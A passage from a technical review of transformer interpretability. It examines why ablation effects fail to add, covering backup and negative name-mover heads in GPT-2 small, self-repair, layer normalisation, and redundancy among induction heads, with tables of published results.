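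Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because every component's signal has to pass through it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that can arise there too. A model may have one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A learned map can join them, so that patching the subject's gender changes the verb's number, even though the model does not connect the two. Unlike a dormant direction, the verb direction is active in normal use. Sutter and colleagues found such features in syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than DAS's rotations. They also cite a result from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any network to any algorithm.

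### Checks for a claim about a head's subspace

If a head is supposed to signal a feature through a particular subspace, several measurements can test the claim:

- Compare the head's output along the subspace on prompts that differ only in the feature. If it does not vary, the subspace carries no signal there.
- Patch the head's whole output. If this does nothing while the subspace patch has a large effect, the rest of the head's output normally cancels the subspace's contribution. The two parts could both be real, but the head then sends no net signal.
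- Remove whatever the proposed readers cannot read, rescale the remaining direction to length 1, and patch again. Most of the effect should remain.
- Repeat the patch with the readers' attention patterns frozen. If the inhibition signal works by redirecting the name-movers, freezing their attention should remove most of its effect.
- Compare the subspace with a random one of the same dimension. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) did this for a subspace that tracks the length of a line of text, and ablating it had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. The paper warns that a subspace may also carry unrelated features.
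- Choose the subspace by something other than its effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces whose activations depend little on one another. This would reject the direction (1, 1)/√2 in the two-number example, because its coordinate and the perpendicular one are always equal on the two prompts. Low dependence doesn't show that later layers read the subspace, however.
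- Test on new prompts and report where the patch fails. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, divide inputs into those that a proposed explanation handles well and those that it handles badly. For the inhibition subspaces, this would mean finding out what distinguishes the 35% of patches that flip the answer.
- If two heads supposedly use separate subspaces, measure how much each head's output varies along the other's direction. A patch in the shared residual stream cannot settle this, since it can transfer both heads' signals at once.

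## Name-mover heads in GPT-2 small and the heads that replace them

Effects can also fail to add because other heads change their output when one is removed. If a later head contributes more once an earlier one is gone, removing either one hurts performance only a little, but removing both hurts it a lot. This explanation doesn't depend on which subspaces the heads write to. The best-studied case is the group of heads that write the answer in the indirect object task.

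### Three groups of heads that write names

In GPT-2 small, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the name-movers, which raise the logit of "Mary", and heads 10.7 and 11.10 are the negative name-movers, which lower it. Wang and colleagues also identified eight backup name-movers, all in layers 9 to 11, which contribute much more when the name-movers are removed.

A backup head in layer 9 writes the same vector with or without the name-movers, because heads in the same layer read the same residual stream and no name-mover comes before layer 9. Ablating that backup can still have a larger effect once the name-movers have been ablated, but only because later components respond differently. Backups in layers 10 and 11 can change what they write.

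Gong and colleagues measured the reactions by setting the outputs of the three name-movers to zero. The table shows how much each group contributes directly to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

| Heads | Intact model | Name-movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

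The name-movers' direct contribution is almost as large as the whole logit difference, yet removing them lowers the logit difference by only 0.28. The backups compensate for less than half of the lost contribution. The other heads compensate for slightly more than the backups do, because their total contribution changes from negative to positive. The two negative name-movers among them probably account for much of this change, since they may have less to suppress when there is less "Mary" in the residual stream.

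A further experiment by Gong and colleagues supports this reading. They removed the name-movers and held chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model, so those heads could not react. Holding the eight backups fixed lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. Holding fixed the eight heads whose direct contributions had changed most lowered it by 1.62, and that group repeatedly included negative head 10.7. They did not report the effect of fixing 10.7 alone, so its share of the 1.62 is unknown. The 0.57 drop is about half of the backups' increase of 1.11, perhaps because other heads compensate when the backups are held fixed.

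The backup heads respond gradually to the loss of the name-movers. Scaling the name-movers' outputs down by a quarter made the backups' outputs about 4% longer on average, and removing the name-movers completely made the backups' outputs 15% longer. The backups' direct contribution tripled, with head 10.6, for instance, rising from 0.07 to 0.21, so they seem mostly to change what they write rather than how much.

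### Whether these heads write in the same direction

All these heads affect the score of "Mary" relative to "John", so each writes partly along the direction that separates the two names. The name-movers and backups write in the positive direction, and the negative name-movers write in the negative direction. But this overlap may be a small part of what they write. Gong and colleagues measured how much of each backup's effect on the scores of the whole vocabulary lay along the contrast between the two names. The share was below 1% for every backup and averaged 0.2%. They did not measure how much the heads' write subspaces overlap, so the rest of what the heads write could be similar or quite different, and it is unclear whether they share a subspace.

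The effects of removing name-mover heads don't add up because removing some heads changes what others write. This can happen whether the heads write to the same subspace or to separate ones.

A shared direction could still trigger the other heads' reaction to removing the name-movers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) draws on earlier work on copy suppression, in which certain heads undo part of what earlier heads wrote, and undo less of it when those earlier heads are removed. If the negative name-movers work this way, they may respond to the total amount of "Mary" in the residual stream, whichever heads wrote it. One could test this by removing the name-movers, adding a vector along the name direction, and checking whether the negative heads and the backups return to their usual outputs.

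### Removing the groups separately and together

Gong and colleagues compared the effect of ablating each group with the sum of the effects of ablating its heads one at a time.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint effect. Removing the same number of random heads had roughly additive effects, so removing eleven heads does not by itself produce this excess.

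Within the group of name-movers, by contrast, the effects of removing heads nearly add, even though the rest of the model makes up for about 90% of the heads' direct contribution. Effects can add despite heavy compensation as long as the compensation is roughly proportional to what is missing, so that removing a second name-mover has about as much effect as removing the first.

In the intact model, the eleven heads directly contribute 3.09 to the logit difference, but removing them all lowers it by only 1.30, to about half its original value. Other components must therefore also compensate, by about 1.8.

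### Finding backups by how much their effect grows

Because a backup matters little in the intact model, ranking heads by their importance there tends to miss it. Gong and colleagues instead rank each head u by how much its ablation effect grows after they remove a chosen set S:

score(u) = E(effect of u with S removed) − E(effect of u in the intact model)

Each effect is a change v in the logits of the whole vocabulary, and E is the average of vᵀFv, with the same matrix F as in the approximation to KL. A head scores zero if its importance is the same in both states, whether high or low. A backup head scores above zero. The score measures how much the size of an effect grows, so it can be positive even if the change in the effect does not help the right answer.

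They tested the score by removing the three name-movers and ranking the other 141 heads. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| What the ranking uses | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the ablation effect | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate of importance | Intact | 0.665 |
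| Size of the ablation effect | Name-movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth of the ablation effect (the conditional score) | Both | 0.941 |
| Growth of the gradient estimate | Both | 0.938 |
| Change in direct contribution to "Mary" over "John" | Both | 0.971 |
| Correlation of output size with the name-movers' | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to "Mary" from the last token | Intact | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since the comparison works almost as well with gradients as with ablations. The 0.971 is weaker evidence than it appears, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backup heads by a similar measurement.

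The last two rows limit what we can conclude about the intact model. Measures of importance taken in the intact model do badly, but the backups already look like name-movers before any heads are removed. On average they attend to "Mary" with a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. This attention pattern helps only a researcher who knows what name-movers do, whereas the conditional score needs just the set of heads to remove.

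With only eight backups among 141 heads, an AUC of 0.941 also leaves room for many errors. Only four of the backups rank in the top eight, and about six in the top twenty. Some of the other high-ranking heads may be undocumented backups. To check, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set without ablating anything. They selected heads that attend to "Mary" and copy names, and treated the three with the largest direct contributions as primary heads. These were the three known name-movers. Five heads with weak contributions served as the new backups. Three were on the original list, and two, 11.1 and 11.6, were not. The conditional score reached 0.983 on this set, while ranking by single ablations in the intact model reached 0.444.

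#### Whether the growth is specific to the name-movers

To test whether any large disturbance would make late heads matter more, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the task, and size of the change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups' growth therefore depends on which heads are missing. Restricting the ranking to layers 9 to 11, where all the backups are, lowered the AUC only to 0.909, so the score isn't just picking out late heads.

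Removing the four inhibition heads gave 0.688, between the other two results. This may be because the name-movers depend on the inhibition signal to select between the names, so removing it leaves them in place but reduces their effect.

#### Whether the selected heads do the backups' job

Gong and colleagues also asked whether the top eight heads play the same role as the documented backups. In one test, they kept only the heads in a circuit, replaced the others with their averages, and measured how much the logit difference changed when they also removed the name-movers. The error is the gap between this change and the one in the full model. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.24 after adding the top eight heads, 0.30 for the documented circuit, and 0.50 after adding random heads. Ranking heads by the size of their effect with the name-movers removed gave the lowest error, 0.18,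 even though it finds few backups, so a low error doesn't show that a selection contains the right heads.

In the other test, they removed the name-movers together with eight selected heads and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average for heads selected by the conditional score, only slightly closer than the 1.24 for random heads. The score's selection also reproduced the next-token distribution better, with a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47.

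#### Results on other models

No other model has an established list of backup heads. In eight models from six families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads, then ten more heads chosen by the conditional score, and measured how badly the model predicted repeated text. In every model, the damage was greater than with ten random heads, by factors from 1.9 to 22.5, with an average of 6.7 when model families were weighted equally. The best gradient method, which uses only the intact model, averaged 6.9. The conditional score's large advantage in GPT-2 small therefore did not carry over to this test, which measures damage and does not distinguish backups from other heads that matter.

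They also tested the score against a direct measure of repair in GPT-2 small. For each of four kinds of head, on three prompt forms, they removed the main heads, fixed one other head's output at its value in the intact model, and recorded how much further performance fell. The correlation between the score's ranking and this measure was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. The score is much better at finding the documented backups than at predicting how much each head contributes to the repair.

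### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

In the co-ablation experiments, Aghilar and colleagues started from the intact model and removed heads. They tested all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the same circuit: the three name-movers, the four inhibition heads, induction head 5.5, duplicate-token head 3.0 and previous-token head 4.11. For each subset, they replaced the outputs of its heads with their averages and left the rest of the ten intact. The other heads in the model, including the backups and negative name-movers, could still change their outputs in response.

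They split each head's contribution into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, as in the softmax example. A head's gain is how much restoring it adds to the logit difference, and a context is a choice of which other heads are intact. The unique part is again the head's smallest gain across all contexts.

For a pair of heads, they compare the gain from restoring both with the sum of the gains from restoring each, again in context C:

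Δ(C) = gain(1,2 | C) − gain(1 | C) − gain(2 | C)

The pair's synergy is the largest positive value of Δ across all 256 contexts, and its redundancy is the absolute value of the most negative one. A pair can have both because the sign of Δ can change with the context.

| Pair of heads | Number of pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two name-movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
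| Induction and inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The only purely redundant pair is duplicate-token head 3.0 with induction head 5.5. Restoring both never gave more than the sum of the separate gains in any context. This fits their roles, since both send the inhibition heads the position of the first "John", and if one signal is enough, the second adds less. But this is only one pair, and the result doesn't show whether the two heads write along the same directions. Two separate signals would also look redundant if they pushed the same softmax towards its limit.

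Most of the synergistic pairs connect successive steps in the circuit. The inhibition heads pass on what the induction head supplies, so restoring either without the other has less effect. When heads are ablated from the intact model, the same dependence appears as a negative interaction.

Pairs of inhibition heads are mildly synergistic. These heads wrote along several different directions in the previous experiments, but their synergy is not evidence of that. All four heads act on the name-movers' attention, and in the softmax calculation the sign of the interaction depended on the starting attention, not on the directions of the writes. Both signs also appear here, and each figure comes from the most extreme context for its pair, so neither figure shows how the heads usually combine.

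Name-mover pairs have both synergy and redundancy. Pairs of name-movers and pairs of inhibition heads both have more synergy than redundancy on average, although Aghilar and colleagues, who report these averages, describe pairs with the same role as mainly redundant. Surprisingly for heads that write the answer, restoring a single name-mover with the other nine heads ablated lowers the logit difference, by 0.052 for 9.9 and by 0.235 for 10.0. The inhibition heads are ablated too, so a name-mover receives little information about which name to avoid.

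Head 9.6 has a unique part of −1.214, meaning that in at least one context restoring it lowers the logit difference by more than 1.2. Aghilar and colleagues regard this as consistent with backup behaviour. But 9.6 is one of the three primary name-movers, and if another head only replaced it, restoring it should make almost no difference. A loss this large requires more than replacement, such as other heads overcompensating while 9.6 is absent.

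### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, had produced the backup heads. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout. They called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for, and ablated whole attention layers rather than single heads. For each prompt, they replaced a layer's output at the last token with its output from 15 other prompts in turn. They measured how much every later layer directly contributed to the most likely answer before and after ablation. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. The total effect should be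 at least as large if ablation only removed the layer's contribution and disrupted what depended on it.

Two changes in later layers caused the shortfall. In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, a later attention layer, layer 20, contributed more after the ablation, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which often lower the score of the leading answer in the intact model, lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted that answer was ablated.

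Responses to ablation were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. They were most regular for layer 23 of 32, whose direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the response. But nearly all of that response came from MLPs, so the most predictable case of compensation was mainly a reduction in suppression rather than other heads taking over.

This difference affects whether effects add. Suppose two heads each raise the answer's logit by 1, and a later MLP subtracts 70% of their combined contribution, leaving 0.6. Removing either head lowers this total by 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 0.6, so the heads' effects add exactly even though the MLP cancels most of each one. Now suppose there is no MLP, but a backup activates only when both heads are removed. Removing either head would then lower the logit by 1, but removing both would lower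 it by less than 2, because the backup would make up part of the loss. McGrath and colleagues found the compensation roughly linear, which is closer to the first case. They did not ablate several layers together, so they didn't test additivity directly.

### Self-repair of single heads in ordinary text

Whole layers are large components, and prompts about facts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads on samples of the text used for training. They studied GPT-2 small and medium, several Pythia models and Llama-7B, using a million tokens for the smaller models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

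self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 directly and its ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many later heads showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effects were largest. Repair was usually incomplete and varied widely across tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's lost direct effect, so the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head. An average over many prompts can therefore hide cases with different interactions.

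Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to individual MLP neurons. As in the late layers of Chinchilla, some neurons lower the score that a head raises, and lower it less when the head is removed. For one head in Llama-7B, the most important of 11,008 neurons repaired at least 10% of the direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. But the neurons responsible for the repair differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the selected tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, so a few strong neurons are only part of the mechanism.

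### How normalisation alone repairs a logit

Some heads show self-repair with no later head or MLP to respond. In the Pythia models, attention and MLP run side by side in each layer, so only the final normalisation comes after the heads of the last layer. Rushing and Nanda derived its effect. If S is the scaling factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, their formula can be rearranged as

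new logit = (S / S′) · (old logit + change in direct effect)

The factor S is proportional to the length of the stream, apart from a constant shift that the normalisation removes. A useful head tends to write in a direction similar to the rest of the stream, so removing it usually shortens the stream. S′ is then smaller than S, so dividing by it enlarges everything that remains, including the correct token's logit.

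Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. Without rescaling, removing the head would leave 9.5. With rescaling, the logit is 1.02 · 9.5 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. The small change in scale offsets over a third of the direct effect because it applies to the whole remaining logit.

The size of this effect depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the stream became shorter on 100% of the selected tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been increasing it.

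Rushing and Nanda estimate the contribution of normalisation at around 30%, but they define this figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. They calculate it only on the tokens where a head has its largest direct effect, and they limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. They advise treating the result as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

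In the indirect object task, the final normalisation can explain very little of the repair. Without the name-movers' direct contribution of 2.52, the logit difference of 2.57 would fall to about 0.05. Normalisation rescales what is left, so it would have to multiply this difference by more than 40 to bring it back to 2.29. It can repair the logit of a single token more effectively because that logit is often large.

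Normalisation also acts before every earlier read, where it could change how the backups respond. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling factors fixed, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Normalisation therefore accounts for some of the backups' growth, but it mainly makes them harder to distinguish from other heads.

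### How far backups are artefacts of ablation

Ablation can put the model into a state that no text would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that this may cause some of the apparent repair. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding normalisation fixed. The backups in GPT-2 small pass several checks for this problem. Gong and colleagues repeated the ranking with mean values, values from other prompts and random values with matching statistics, and the AUC was between 0.961 and 0.974, slightly higher than with zeros. Removing the name-movers also has a small effect under different methods, reducing the logit difference by 5% in Wang and colleagues' experiment and by 11% with Gong and colleagues' zero ablation.

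Rushing and Nanda also report that, on a wider range of text, the backup heads sometimes move names in the intact model. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name-movers normally read, the backups began to move names too. Ablation therefore does not create this ability, and "backup" describes the heads' role on this task better than it describes their general function.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can respond to the same signal that a name is needed. The first head to respond supplies the name and may also write a signal that this has been done, which suppresses later heads. Removing the first head leaves the original signal in place, so a later head responds. They call the broader idea iterative inference, in which each layer improves the current prediction of the next token and responds to whatever error remains.

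Some heads react to their own output in this way. When Rushing and Nanda added three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to the stream that the same head reads, its direct effect fell. But they also note informally that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to show self-repair. If this is right, the explanation covers only some tasks. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) observed that even small transformers trained only on clean sequences recover from damaged prompts. This is a separate problem because the damage is in the input.

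Ablation is better evidence that the backups exist than of how large the interaction is. The figure of 0.72 comes from prompts on which all three name-movers are ablated while the rest of the model computes their inputs as usual. Ordinary text may rarely or never produce that combination. Comparing natural prompts on which the name-movers write strongly with similar prompts on which they write weakly would show whether the backups make up the difference without an ablation.

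## Induction heads: different specialities and one shared subspace

Induction heads continue patterns from earlier in the text. After "A B … A", they raise the score of B, whatever tokens A and B are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies them on repeated sequences of random tokens, which can be predicted only from the earlier copy. A previous-token head copies A to B's position, which lets the induction head find B through its keys.

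Language models contain many induction heads, though one would seem to be enough. In GPT-2 small, the five with the strongest induction attention are 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10. Research shows that induction heads respond to different kinds of repetition, which would help them act as separate controls, but also that they depend on the same earlier signals, which would make them strengthen and weaken together.

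### Long and short matches

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Its input was the outputs of the layer's 12 heads, taken before W_O expands them and joined end to end, with 64 numbers per head. Each feature therefore splits into 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature.

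Several of the features that depend most on head 5.1 were active only where at least two tokens in a row had repeated, as in "A B C … A B", where C comes next. The features of head 5.5 mostly required only one repeated token.

They then tested this difference without the autoencoder, using the induction score, a head's average attention to the token that should come next. On random tokens with a one-token match, head 5.1 scored below 0.3 and head 5.5 scored about 0.7. With longer matches, head 5.1 rose above 0.7. They also took long matches from real text and replaced one token to leave only a one-token match. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

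Induction heads do not always specialise in this way. Kissane and colleagues cite earlier work on a two-layer model in which both induction heads responded to long matches. Even in GPT-2 small, the two heads overlap on long exact repetitions, where nearly every match is long.

Induction heads can also have other jobs. From the ten main features of each head, Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two tasks. In the indirect object task, induction heads help signal the position of the first "John". Three features in layer 5 suggested what this signal contains, because they were active on a repeated name that had appeared earlier before or after "and".

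To check, Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts. Outputs from prompts with different names and added filler text, but the same order around "and", preserved 93% of the logit difference, where zero ablation counts as 0%. Outputs from prompts that only changed "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. So the signal depends heavily on "and" and is not simply a count of names. The experiment replaced whole attention layers, so it doesn't show how much of the signal comes from the induction heads.

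### Which earlier copy a head attends to

If a word has occurred several times, an induction head could attend to the token after any of those occurrences. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and looked at induction heads in layer 15. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest copy, head 6 mostly to the first, and head 4 about equally to all of them. Head 7 also attended to all the copies, but its attention spread to the tokens around each match.

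When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third copy, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In another test, they mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase in random order. Head 7 at first attended equally to all versions, and later mostly to earlier copies of the current one. Saanum and Schulz suggest that the head adapts as it goes through the text, perhaps using a prediction error signal. A simpler possibility is that it needs a long match, as head 5.1 does in GPT-2 small. The three versions differ only in word order, so a longer match is enough to tell them apart.

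These differences affect additivity by making the heads' overlap depend on the text. When all the copies are identical, heads 1 and 6 copy the same token from different places. But if a word has had different successors, head 1 would mainly copy the most recent one and head 6 the earliest, so ablating the two heads would push the prediction in opposite directions. Saanum and Schulz recorded only attention patterns and did not ablate any heads, so this effect is untested.

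### Removing induction heads from a small model

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) removed heads from a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Each input showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could find the answer only by copying it from the input. All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some extent, and head 3 was the strongest.

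| Heads active in the second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except head 3 | about 98% |
| Only head 3 | about 98% |
| Only head 2 | 75% |
| Only head 5 | 65% |

Removing any one of the other seven heads made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues call the heads additive because the loss fell with each head they switched on, from strongest to weakest. This is a weaker claim than that the joint effect equals the sum of the individual effects.

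The effects on accuracy are far from additive. Removing head 3 lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and so does removing the other seven together. If the model without any of the eight could only guess between the two labels it had seen, removing them all would lower accuracy by about 50 points, an interaction of about +46 beyond the sum of the two separate effects.

But the effects of these heads on the logits must add, apart from any final normalisation. All eight heads read the same stream and no layer follows them, so none can change its output when another is removed, and the unembedding is linear. The interaction comes from measuring accuracy, which stops improving once the correct label has the highest logit. This makes the heads look like backups for one another, although none of them compensates for a missing head. The experiment also can't show whether the heads write to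 separate subspaces, because a linear unembedding adds their outputs whatever the angle between them.

Singh and colleagues also asked why the model develops so many induction heads. They trained versions with only one active head in the second layer. Each of the eight heads learned the task on its own, but later in training than the full model did. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning, even though the finished model doesn't need them.

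Another possibility is that the weaker heads specialise in correcting head 3's errors, but the evidence is mixed. On its own, head 3 got 1,553 of 78,400 sequences wrong. Head 5 scored 56% on these, below its usual 65%, which suggests those sequences are simply harder. But when Singh and colleagues forced each head to attend perfectly, head 3 made more copying errors on two of the five labels, while heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those labels. This is some evidence that the heads differ in what they write as well as where they attend.

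The induction heads' inputs overlap. The first layer has three previous-token heads. Singh and colleagues tested each connection by leaving one head active in each layer, and found that one previous-token head could drive three different induction heads and that induction head 3 could use any of the three previous-token heads.

### A community of heads in GPT-2 small

The weights of GPT-2 small show a similar overlap. Wang ranked possible connections between heads by composition score. For each of the five induction heads, previous-token head 4.11 ranked first among the heads that write to its keys. Wang then kept the 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections that were strongest relative to others of the same kind and distance, and used a standard clustering algorithm to group the heads into communities. In each of ten runs, one community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads.

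To measure how much this community matters, Wang used prompts with 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small, the loss falls from 12.61 to 0.21 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), a gain of 12.40. The table shows the share of this gain that disappears under mean ablation, and the median share for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

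| Heads ablated | Number | Gain destroyed | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Remaining heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| 4.11 and the remaining heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The interaction between the five induction heads and the other 25 is

94.7 − 60.8 − 72.9 = −39.0 percentage points

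A relay produces this sign, so the induction heads may depend on signals from the other 25. The two effects sum to 133.7% of the gain, so a large overlap was almost inevitable.

The 25 heads interact with one another in the opposite direction. The interaction between 4.11 and the remaining 24 is

72.9 − 1.9 − 13.5 = +57.5 percentage points

Removing either part alone has little effect, but removing both has a large one, possibly because several heads can supply the information the induction heads need, so the others suffice when 4.11 is missing. Splitting the community into three parts gives a total interaction of 94.7 − 76.2 = +18.5, which is the sum of +57.5 and −39.0. Wang says that removing the whole community destroys far more than the sum of its parts, and takes this as a sign of redundancy. This holds for the three-part split, but the interaction in the two-part split has the opposite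 sign.

Some of the positive interaction could come from measuring loss rather than logits. Suppose the right token has one competitor and trails it by 4 logits without two heads, each of which adds 4 to the right token's lead. The loss is 0.02 with both heads, 0.69 with one and 4.02 with neither. Removing both raises the loss about three times as much as the two single removals combined, although the effects on the logits add exactly. The negative interaction can't arise this way if both groups simply raise the right token's score, so it is better evidence that one group's effect depends on the other.

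Ablating the five heads leaves 39% of the gain, so they are not the only heads that copy. The five are the heads above a cutoff in a ranking by attention. The 24 remaining heads are harder to assess, because ablating one of the random sets that Wang compared them with removed 36.1% of the gain, more than ablating the 24 did.

Wang repeated the experiment in five other models. The table divides each community into heads that are among the top five induction heads and heads that are not. The last column is the median for random sets of the same size from outside the community.

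| Model | Community size | Induction heads | Rest | Whole | Interaction | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | −39.0 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | +13.3 | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 1.0% | 102.0% | 108.5% | +5.5 | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | −62.9 | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 18.5% | 92.1% | 86.2% | −24.4 | 6.9% |
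| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 35.7% | 96.9% | 97.1% | −35.5 | 2.9% |

Shares above 100% mean that the model predicts the second block worse than the first. The GPT-Neo result is uninformative because removing random heads does so much damage. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of 1,024 heads, which is too many for a separate control set with the same number in each layer. The 2.9% therefore comes from control heads distributed differently over the layers.

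In GPT-2 medium and large, the induction heads hardly matter on their own. Wang attributes this to the rest of the community compensating. These models may also just have more than five good induction heads, in which case removing the top five would have little effect even if no other head changed its output.

### Two directions whose deletion stops induction

Wang also looked for directions of the residual stream that many heads use in common. For a direction v of length 1, the score is

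score(v) = Σ ‖Xᵀv‖² / ‖X‖²

summed over the query, key, value and output matrices X of every head, together with the embedding and unembedding matrices. Each term is the share of a matrix's squared weight that lies along v, so v scores highly if many components read or write along it. The best set of perpendicular directions consists of the eigenvectors of the matrix Σ XXᵀ / ‖X‖².

Wang kept the two most position-specific of the ten highest-scoring directions. Position specificity was a direction's alignment with the position embeddings divided by its alignment with the token embeddings. Wang reasoned that induction depends on token order, and that deleting directions with a lot of token content would damage every kind of prediction.

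The Pythia models have no position embeddings, so Wang estimated their position signal by running 32 sequences of random tokens and averaging the middle-layer stream at each position. The directions chosen for these models therefore depend on activations as well as weights.

To delete the two directions, Wang subtracted the part of the stream that lies in their plane, before every layer and before the unembedding. This destroyed 82–96% of the induction gain in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The table compares the chosen plane with four others:

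- the two directions in which the stream varies most on ordinary text
- the two coordinates with the largest activations
- the two main directions of the position signal
- random planes

| Model | Chosen plane | Most variation | Largest coordinates | Main position directions | Random | Rise in text loss, chosen plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 87.4% | 57.5% | 31.3% | 0.2% | 1.6 nats |
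| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 88.5% | 71.2% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 3.4 nats |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 86.6% | −19.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 1.3 nats |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 42.0% | 35.4% | 32.1% | 3.0% | 8.1 nats |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 78.0% | 83.5% | 87.9% | 0.2% | 9.7 nats |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 84.5% | 36.5% | 68.1% | 0.2% | 8.6 nats |

The random planes show that deleting two arbitrary dimensions is not enough to stop induction. Wang excluded GPT-Neo because deleting random planes destroyed 60–98% of its gain. How the directions are chosen also matters. In Pythia-160m, deleting the two highest-scoring directions, chosen without regard to position, destroyed only 46% of the gain.

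Deleting the plane of greatest variation also stops induction. It destroys slightly more of it than deleting the chosen plane does in GPT-2 medium and large, and nearly as much in GPT-2 small, even though the two planes there are almost perpendicular (the cosines of their principal angles are 0.29 and 0.07). But it does more general damage, raising the loss on ordinary text by 7.0 nats, compared with 1.6 for the chosen plane. Deleting two dimensions is not always enough. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting a third raised the share of induction destroyed from 85.9% to 97.7%.

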